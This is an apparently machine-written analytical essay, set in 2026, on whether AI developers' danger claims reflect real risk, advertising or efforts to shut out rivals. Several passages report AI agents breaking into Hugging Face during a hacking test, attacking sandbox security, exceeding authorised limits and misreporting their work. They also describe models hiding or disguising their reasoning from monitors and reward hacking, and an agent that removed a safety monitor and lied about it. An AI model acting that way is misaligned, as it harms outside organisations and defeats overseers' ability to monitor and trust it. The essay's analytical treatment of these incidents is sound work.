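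This is a much more specific capability claim than Meta made for Voicebox, and outsiders can eventually check part of it. OpenAI was reporting the two unknown flaws to V8's maintainers, who can confirm that they are real. The Critical rating is harder to confirm because it requires success against "many" protected systems, and the announcement describes one browser and one operating system.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking functions, and approved defenders were to get access later. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on refusals and filters. It tested Astra with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had about an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried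 ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also watches for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need that August to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had models that were very good at hacking, but they disagreed about whether to slow down, so a pause is not a direct measure of how dangerous a model is.

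### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's August announcements followed an accident in July, when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

This incident is better evidence of danger than a developer's announcement, because OpenAI did not choose the event or control the news of it, and the victim was another company with its own records. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR believed they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

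OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tightening its research systems after the breach caused "great cost and delays". It paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and held its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quotes Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, as saying in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI could have attracted attention with less expense and delay, which suggests that publicity was not its only motive.

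The agents behind the breach were taking a test that told them to write exploits, and they ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses for the public, so the breach does not show that they would attack anyone during ordinary office work. OpenAI later built a trap from the hardest tasks in that test, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem it was given. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs, so the behaviour was not a one-off under those conditions.

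Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta had also seen models break out of test environments, and that the UK's AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own hacking tests. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's independent record is evidence that the problem is not limited to OpenAI's test systems.

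### GPT-6.1 Astra and the Muse delay

OpenAI designed the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra to protect against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour. The model had trouble staying within what users had authorised and fell short in how it reported its work to them, according to Saachi Jain of OpenAI.

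Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and "avoiding laziness", CBS News reported. An agent that gives up at the first error message is safe but not very useful, while one that keeps trying finishes more work but may also try to get around deliberate restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the persistence that made it a better product was probably connected with the fault. The statement gave no scores, so outsiders could not tell how far the model fell below the required standard.

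OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted was just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated the new model Critical for hacking, and it was the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI research. So OpenAI will release a model rated Critical if it thinks its safeguards are adequate, even though it held back the earlier model for failing to follow instructions.

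Good results on such tests do not guarantee good behaviour in use. GPT-6 Astra made no attempt on the targets in OpenAI's trap, and the company called it its most aligned model. But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported at its release that it was also better at avoiding monitoring. In October, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI said that an agent running GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. One incident is not enough to estimate how often the model fails in use.

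In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. "Safety and security" could refer to misuse, misalignment or weak protection of the model's weights, so outsiders cannot tell which of the model's abilities to test. Zuckerberg also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, which makes it hard to read the delay as part of a campaign for stricter rules.

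### Why keeping a model internal is only a partial remedy

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers, who give agents access to their files, email and company systems. A model that ignores limits could do damage there. A developer that keeps such a model to itself has fewer copies to monitor, with more experts available to monitor them.

The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test at OpenAI, so refusing to release the model would not have prevented it. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack. If so, its agents were more dangerous in the laboratory than in customers' hands. The company had been monitoring its highest-risk training and internal use, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

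Developers also use unreleased models for real work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic uses "heavily" for coding, agent tasks and producing data. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2 and that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, so its decision not to release this model is not a claim that the model is dangerous. Even so, a model the public never sees can write software and act on a company's systems every day.

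An internal model runs close to the systems meant to control it. In the Framework, OpenAI warns that a model able to get past its isolation and monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". Limiting which customers get access doesn't address this risk, so a developer has to rely on stronger isolation, better monitoring and, if those fail, a pause in training or internal use. OpenAI used all of these measures in 2026. After further incidents in September, it again paused training of its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reported that the company resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

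These measures are harder for outsiders to see than a cancelled release, because only the company knows how many copies of a model are running on its servers and what those copies can access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal use, which helps, but readers still depend on the company for the information.

### The warnings of November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

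The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. The second is that developers monitor models by reading the reasoning that models write out before acting, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

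Mills names none of these sources, and some work outside the two companies. Readers cannot tell how many had used the models themselves, or how common their view is among staff. The headline, "models too powerful to ever release", overstates the article, since some of the insiders expected a solution. Still, the account fits what OpenAI and AISI had already reported about agents that exceeded their limits, and employees who own shares have a financial reason not to alarm investors. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that the public should "hear directly from these employees", as IBTimes UK reported. Testimony from named employees would remove much of the uncertainty.

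In their published replies, neither company disputed the central claim. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said its responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Employees had also told Mills they feared executives would put profits first, and IBTimes UK noted that the article included no response from executives on this point.

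Some sources favoured keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and selling narrower products for business, science and mathematics. GPT-Rosalind is an early example of a specialised product with restricted access. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers also warned of risks from internal testing and use. This plan would therefore not solve the problem of July.

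Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on developing models instead of releasing them. In his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked developers to agree on a level of ability that none would exceed until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers had used the same measure for GPT-2.

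Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, given as the logarithm of perplexity. The Vanguard USA lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain about each word fragment as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with about 2.1 for the model that scored 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

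Publishing these numbers showed competitors how far OpenAI had got, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them anyway. But outsiders cannot reproduce the scores, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doubted whether different companies' scores are comparable, and that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that nobody has specified how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it.

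A limit on development would address the danger inside companies, which withholding a finished model does not. But perplexity by itself is a poor guide to that danger. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes that a model can become far more capable by reasoning step by step without its perplexity improving. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model stays within its limits, and the reward-based training that worried Mills's sources comes after the stage that perplexity measures. Pachocki did propose using "other measurements" as well, and an agreement would depend heavily on what those were. Reportedly, no other developer had agreed to the plan by the end of November.

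## Are danger claims a form of advertising?

Many critics say that developers call their models dangerous to advertise the models or the companies themselves. This can be called the publicity charge. It seems strange at first, because danger usually puts buyers off. Brian Phillips of The Ringer, quoted in an article for the media watchdog FAIR (Naureckas, 2026), notes that the head of Ford does not promote a new pickup truck by frightening people.

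Unlike with trucks, the ability that makes an AI model dangerous is often the one customers want. A model that can help a thief break into a bank's network can also help the bank find and fix the weakness. So a developer that says such a model is too powerful for the public is also telling the bank that the model is worth paying for, and the press spreads that message for free. Naureckas jokes in a headline that a company able to destroy the world could surely help a hedge fund.

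Withholding the model also prevents disappointment, because people who cannot try it cannot find out where it fails and have to judge it by examples the developer chose. Claude Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, and the maintainers accepted only one, which was minor. If anyone could have run the model in April, more results like that might have appeared alongside the first headlines.

The advertising argument is more convincing for claims about misuse than for claims about misalignment. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, which is a dangerous defect that would put customers off.

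### From "criti-hype" to "doom trolling"

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation in the United States, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype of the technologies it critiques". The paper contrasts "wishful worries" about a mythical version of a technology with the "actual agonies" that the real technology causes. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, treated emotion-reading software mainly as a tool for manipulating whole populations, until campaigners drew attention to the harm it was already doing.

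Vinsel argued that critics of technology help to spread companies' boasts by turning them into warnings. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he complains that researchers who denounce the harms of technology often study hyped inventions that few people use yet. People who call danger claims advertising go further and accuse companies of writing the alarming criticism themselves and profiting from it, which needs separate evidence about the companies.

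Several people accused AI developers in 2026 of using danger claims as advertising. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She added that the warnings distract from environmental damage and exploited workers. Outsiders can check whether claims are substantiated, and in mid-May her description was half right for the claims about Mythos Preview. AISI had confirmed much of the model's hacking ability in April, but Anthropic published no good figures until 22 May on how many of the reported flaws were real.

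The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing an animation of its trucks catching fire one after another, then explaining that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He was responding to an Anthropic report on self-improving AI, which warned of a danger the company was still helping to create. His complaint applies less well when a company withholds a model, because the company is at least changing what it does.

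In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that goes back to GPT-2, and points out that some of the people behind OpenAI's 2019 announcement now run Anthropic. But a sincere developer would also warn people, limit access while it built safeguards, and then release the model, so the sequence cannot show whether a developer was sincere. The timing of the release might be better evidence. Marcus notes that Anthropic opened access in June, just as companies had begun to limit their spending on AI, which would have given it a commercial reason to stop waiting.

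Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, called the restriction of Mythos Preview "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to building a bomb and then offering people "a bomb shelter for $100 million". The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use before it charged them. Altman also had a product to sell, as OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April, the day after Shopifreaks published his remarks. By August, OpenAI was also warning the public about Astra.

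### Three versions of the charge

Altman's bomb-shelter comparison does not imply that Mythos Preview was harmless, since a shelter is useful only if the bomb is real. Other critics mean that developers invent or inflate the danger, which is a different accusation and requires different evidence.

| What the critic alleges | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The danger claim is false | Independent tests find no hazardous ability, or show that people could already do the same with other tools |
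| The danger is real but exaggerated | Independent results fall short of the developer's, or the announcement leaves out conditions that made its tests easier |
| The danger is real, and the developer also exploits it to sell | Internal documents show that staff planned the warning around customers, investors or the press |

The evidence suggests that the danger from Mythos Preview was real, since AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs to Firefox both point to a real advance. There is also some evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Reviewers often did not confirm the model's severity ratings, and outsiders cannot yet verify the claim about every major operating system. Microsoft's claim of "human parity" for VALL-E 2 is a clearer case of exaggeration, since it failed most of the tests on varied accents.

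Exploitation is harder to establish, because it concerns motives. Anthropic led its announcement with the thousands of flaws the model had found, although its researchers were more worried by the model's skill at writing exploits. The large number made a better headline, but it was also a simple way to tell software companies that they had a lot of repairs to do, so the choice fits either motive. Emails about how and when the company decided to restrict the model would be much better evidence. Similarly, OpenAI's handling of the press in 2019 shows that the lab wanted coverage, but not why it wanted it.

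A developer that exploits a real danger may deserve criticism, but publicizing the danger doesn't make it smaller. A product can also do harm even when it is oversold. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix, writing as a critic, agrees that companies and journalists spread a great deal of hype, but thinks that critics who only call things hype fail to understand what is going on.

### Did the Mythos announcement bring in revenue?

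Anthropic was growing very quickly when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to iAfrica. The day before the announcement, the company reported a figure of $30 billion, which Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* also cites.

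Revenue had therefore more than tripled in the three months or so before the announcement. At the same percentage growth rate, it would have reached $47 billion around 12 May. The May figure thus shows no clear acceleration after the danger claim, but the publicity may still have helped to sustain growth, because growth this fast normally slows down.

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes Anthropic's growth to demand for Claude's coding abilities and, "more recently", to Mythos. Direct sales of Mythos Preview probably contributed little, since only about 50 organisations had access at first. Even the full $100 million in credits is less than 1% of the $11.56 billion in revenue that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives for the second quarter. A large effect would have to come through reputation, for example if a company read about Mythos and then bought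 a different Claude model.

Some of that may have happened, but the prospectus Anthropic published for investors before selling shares to the public suggests another cause. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Those customers already knew the company and could judge its ordinary models by using them. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from about 950 to 11,900, and publicity could have attracted some of the newcomers.

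Marcus also notes that Anthropic's valuation "leapt up" after the Mythos claim. Three days after the announcement, Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, put the valuation at around $380 billion and thought that withholding the model "could pay off in the long run". By the start of June it was $965 billion. But investors had agreed the lower figure in an earlier funding round, when the company's sales were smaller, so part of the increase reflects sales growth.

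Anthropic's later figures provide no evidence that a frightening reputation alone was enough to sustain its growth. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that revenue grew 145% in the second quarter but only 45% in the third, and that the company's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slower growth partly to Claude models that customers disliked and to competition from OpenAI's Astra.

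An experiment could measure the effect of a danger claim much more directly. Researchers could show corporate buyers the same test results for an unnamed model and randomly assign the buyers to three groups. They would tell the first group that the developer was withholding the model because it was dangerous, tell the second that the developer was withholding it for lack of computing capacity, and give the third no reason to think it was being withheld. If the first group offered to pay the most, the danger claim would be adding to the model's appeal. If the first two groups offered the same amount, and more than the third, scarcity could explain the higher offers.

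### Was Mythos Preview too expensive to release?

Some observers suspect that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could not afford to serve everyone. The company's own comments about how much the model cost to run give this some support. The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* also describes the model as expensive.

Anthropic's accounts, as reported by the Indian Express, show that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that it competes for computing capacity with much richer companies, and warns that a shortage could prevent it from serving customers adequately. Anthropic wrote this in October as a general risk, so the warning is not direct evidence about its capacity in April.

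Anthropic's contracts are more informative about the timing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the ten years from May. Between May and October, it also made or amended agreements worth up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia processors from SpaceX's AI business. Given the size of these contracts, Anthropic probably expected to run short of computing capacity without them. Some of the new capacity may have arrived by June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, so a shortage could explain part of the two-month delay.

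Cost explains the form of the restriction less well. A company whose only problem is cost can charge a high price or make customers queue. Anthropic instead selected organisations that maintain important software and gave them free use. Supplying about 50 organisations would still have taken far less capacity than supplying the public.

Anthropic's later conduct is stronger evidence that danger also mattered. Its public model, Fable 5.1, reportedly still restricts high-risk hacking requests. Cost alone would not explain that restriction, because the public can use Fable 5.1 for other long programming tasks, which also take computing power. Danger and expense were probably both reasons to wait in April.

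Outsiders could weigh the two reasons better if Anthropic published what Mythos Preview cost to run in April and how much spare capacity the company had. Enough capacity for a general release at a price customers would pay would rule out cost as an explanation.

### What did the warnings cost Anthropic?

If danger claims were only advertising, developers would be unlikely to make them when they cost more than they brought in. Withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic some sales. iAfrica expected the company's growth to speed up once more people could buy the model. Yeni Şafak reports that over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, so the company loses money when it keeps its newest model off the market.

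But if Anthropic was short of computing capacity, it probably lost little revenue by withholding Mythos Preview from the public, because the same servers could run other Claude models for paying customers. The argument that lost sales prove Anthropic's sincerity therefore depends largely on whether the company had capacity to spare.

Danger claims can also hurt a developer financially by alarming officials. In June the US government made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had obtained information about software flaws from Fable by rephrasing a question. One commentator told Fortune that the dispute with the government could hurt Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic's April warning may have made officials readier to act, since it had told them what such a model could do. The episode shows that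 danger claims are commercially risky, but it is less clear that Anthropic foresaw this risk in April and knowingly accepted it.

Anthropic also sounded less alarming as its share sale approached. In early September, when it expected to publish its prospectus soon, it told customers that its new models would interrupt them less. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. OpenAI, which was also preparing to sell shares but was further from a sale, was stressing caution about Astra at the time. If warnings about danger reliably attracted investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasise them that month.

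Anthropic's prospectus is harder to interpret, because its warnings could serve as advertising or as legal protection. The company filed a confidential draft on 1 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, and published the document on 26 October. Nearly a third of its 335 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly publish long lists of risks. They have a legal reason to, because investors can sue a company that hides one. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk had until then carried little risk for Anthropic and had helped it stand out from rivals, whereas a prospectus exposes it to liability.

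thezvi read the same prospectus and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be accurate, since lawyers have reason to make the list of risks long and a company selling shares has reason to make each one sound manageable. If thezvi is right about the tone, Anthropic thought that investors would find danger off-putting.

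Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A company that wanted publicity from every act of caution would probably have announced that delay more prominently.

### The share price on 24 November

Anthropic's shares fell sharply on the day Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' unreleased models. If danger claims worked as advertising, news of models too powerful to release should have raised the share price.

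Anthropic had sold the shares at $83 each. They began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, opening at $111.50 and peaking at $115. Mills published the Axios report at 5:45 a.m. New York time on 24 November. By 7:13 a.m., BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported that the shares had dropped below $83 for the first time. Around midday they reached about $76, roughly 12% below the previous day's close, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

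Investors had other reasons to sell. CNA's *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* describes a wider fall in technology shares, worries about high valuations, and rising interest rates that could make data centres more expensive. A filing late the previous evening had also revealed that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, sold more than $280 million of shares the day after trading began. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning that investors were still working out what the company was worth. Inquisitr reported that the cause of the fall was not immediately clear.

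Most of the decline also came before the article. When the shares closed at about $86 on 23 November, around three-quarters of the fall from their peak to the next day's low had already happened. Minute-by-minute prices could show whether Tuesday's fall began before 5:45 a.m., but even a drop just after that might have been a reaction to Amodei's sale.

Even if the Axios report caused part of the fall, that would be weak evidence about developers' own danger claims. Anthropic did not choose to publish the story, and its employees were describing models that the company might be unable to control and therefore to sell. In April, Anthropic had warned mainly about what attackers might do with a model that some customers could already use. Investors might welcome that warning even if the November one frightened them.

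## Are danger claims a way to keep rivals out?

A danger claim can also help a developer by hindering its competitors. The accusation that developers make danger claims for this purpose is often called the moat charge, after the business term for whatever protects a company from competition. A developer could frighten away some of its own customers and still benefit if the same fear led a government to shut out the developer's rivals.

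A danger claim could keep rivals out in three ways. A developer can cite danger as a reason to keep its methods secret, so that others cannot copy them. It can cite danger as a reason to give a powerful model to chosen firms and refuse it to others. It can also use the claim to persuade lawmakers to adopt safety rules that small companies, or companies that publish their models' weights, cannot meet.

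### Why a company might want regulation

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of businesses that welcome rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and being surprised that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules. He compared them to supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted those laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because they removed the legal competition for a day. According to the Cato Institute, Yandle concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it.

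In Yandle's theory, the Baptists can be sincere and alcohol can be harmful, so the fact that someone profits from a safety rule is not evidence that the hazard is unreal. An AI developer can be both Baptist and bootlegger if it fears what its models could do and would also profit from a law restricting them.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a large firm can profit from a rule that makes business more expensive for its rivals. If the firm tries to ruin them by cutting prices, it loses money first and may never earn it back. If it can raise their costs instead, they produce less, the market price rises, and the firm profits at once, even if no rival closes.

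Suppose a rule raises the rivals' cost of producing one more unit by *r*. If the large firm keeps its own output unchanged, the market price rises by

*r* ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ ((1 − *m*) × *s*))

Here *m* is the large firm's market share, *d* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%, and *s* is the percentage by which rivals expand output when the price rises 1%. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. If the firm has 60% of the market, *d* is 1 and *s* is 2, a rule that adds $9 to rivals' unit costs raises the price by $4. If the rule costs the large firm only $1 a unit, the firm earns $3 more on each unit it sells.

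Most AI safety rules add fixed costs. An outside audit, for example, costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so it does not change the cost of serving one more customer. The traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. Fixed costs protect a large firm mainly by driving small competitors out or discouraging them from starting. A rule that cost every developer $10 million a year would have taken about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales.

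Developers of open-weight models could not comply with a law that required them to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model once the weights were public, however much they spent.

### The accusation in 2023 and 2026

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's terms to AI in a June essay with a section titled "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), his Baptists were people caught up in a moral panic about AI, and his bootleggers were those who took advantage of it. In a podcast quoted by Fortune (2023), Andreessen said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers".

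Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and once taught Sam Altman, made a similar accusation that October. He said that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of human extinction, according to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI To Scare Up*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of trying to capture their regulators.

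In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng supported regulating applications, such as a medical device that uses AI, but opposed regulating the underlying models. He also named other motives for restricting open models, including some American officials' fear that adversaries would use them.

In 2023 the critics mostly attacked warnings about extinction, which nobody could test. By 2026 AISI had measured the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and Ng had changed part of his argument. In his newsletter, The Batch, he accepted that attackers might exploit flaws before defenders could fix them and called this "a legitimate risk". But he worried that a real danger would make lobbying for excessive rules harder to resist. He compared such rules to those in the many US states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money, because of a small risk of infection. This version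 of the argument that danger claims keep rivals out is harder to answer than the one from 2023, because proving that the danger exists does not refute it.

### Secrecy

Secrecy protects a developer's lead because rivals have to spend time and money working out what they could otherwise have read. The Verge reported that Anima Anandkumar made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, accusing OpenAI of using its clout to "make ML research more closed and inaccessible". But withholding GPT-2 did little to keep rivals out. OpenAI had published its method, two students built a similar model within about six months, and OpenAI then released the original for free.

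The charge fits the image and voice generators even less well. Google, Meta and Microsoft withheld Imagen, Voicebox and VALL-E 2 but published papers explaining how the models worked. A company trying to hold off competitors would more likely sell the product and hide the method, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size and training details, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI therefore admitted a commercial motive for keeping those details secret, but it was selling the model rather than withholding it.

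Restricting access also makes a model harder to copy through distillation, which is training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Batch. This would be much harder with a model that only about 50 known organisations could use. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably protected Anthropic's lead. It may also have delayed an open-weight copy that criminals could download, so one cannot infer Anthropic's motive from the benefit to the company.

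Cost is a larger obstacle than secrecy for most would-be competitors. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars and says that universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research. If Anthropic published its methods, universities would still lack the computing power to use them, while companies such as OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese developers already have that power and would benefit.

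### Who got into Project Glasswing

Selective access can work like control over a scarce raw material. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes an accusation that the aluminium producer Alcoa made contracts with electric utilities in 1914 to stop them from supplying its rivals. Alcoa bought no electricity from these utilities. The alleged payments were meant to raise its rivals' costs so that Alcoa could charge more for aluminium. Access to the best AI model could be similarly important to companies that write or protect software.

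Anthropic's 11 launch partners for Project Glasswing were mostly very large organizations. Seven were big technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business), and two were security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not among them. The Blaze's *Anthropic says its own new model is too dangerous for the public* (2026) reported accusations of elitism and noted that most of the handpicked companies came from Big Tech.

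The choice favoured some companies over others, but few of the losers were Anthropic's competitors. A smaller security firm without Mythos Preview might have lost customers to CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, for example, but Anthropic does not gain directly when one security firm beats another. It could gain later if partners came to depend on the model, since Mint (2026) reported that they would eventually pay five times the price of Opus for it.

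Mint also argued that Google's participation made the threat more credible, because Google competes directly with Anthropic. This is fairly weak evidence of danger, because participants received free credits, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, so they benefit when its claims are believed. Letting Google in is better evidence against the charge that danger claims are a way to keep rivals out. A company whose main aim was to hold back other AI developers would be unlikely to give its best model to one of the strongest, even if only for defensive security work.

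On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* lists power, water, telecoms and healthcare among the new industries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a report that the countries included Australia, France, India and Japan, all friendly to the United States. BT became the first British company to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*).

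Outsiders cannot check how fairly Anthropic chose the new members. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that the company did not name the partners or their countries. A list of members and rejected applicants would show whether Anthropic applied its stated criterion of how much damage an attack on an organisation's code could do, or favoured its best customers. Anthropic might reasonably keep some names private, since attackers could use the list to find organisations with flaws to fix.

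Access did not satisfy everyone. Canada's national cybersecurity agency got access in June, but BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* pointed out that the country still depended on the will of an American company. Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority told BetaKit that Mythos might be more clever marketing than technological revolution, but that it still exposed Canada's lack of its own AI capacity. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send them fewer reports.

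A small number of partners is consistent with keeping rivals out, but also with a real danger, because every additional user might misuse the model or let someone else in. A more useful test is whether the people shut out are the ones who could cause the stated harm. For Glasswing, the match is reasonably good. Anthropic said it feared attackers, and it gave access to organisations with important systems to defend. It also shut out many honest small firms, but checking thousands of them would have taken time and increased the chance of a mistake.

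### Fable 5 and rival AI researchers

Anthropic's limits on customers' AI development are stronger evidence than Glasswing for the charge that danger claims keep rivals out. Besides limiting help with hacking and dangerous biology, the company blocked them from using Claude Fable 5 to develop frontier AI. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic's own researchers were using Fable and Mythos to automate much of that work.

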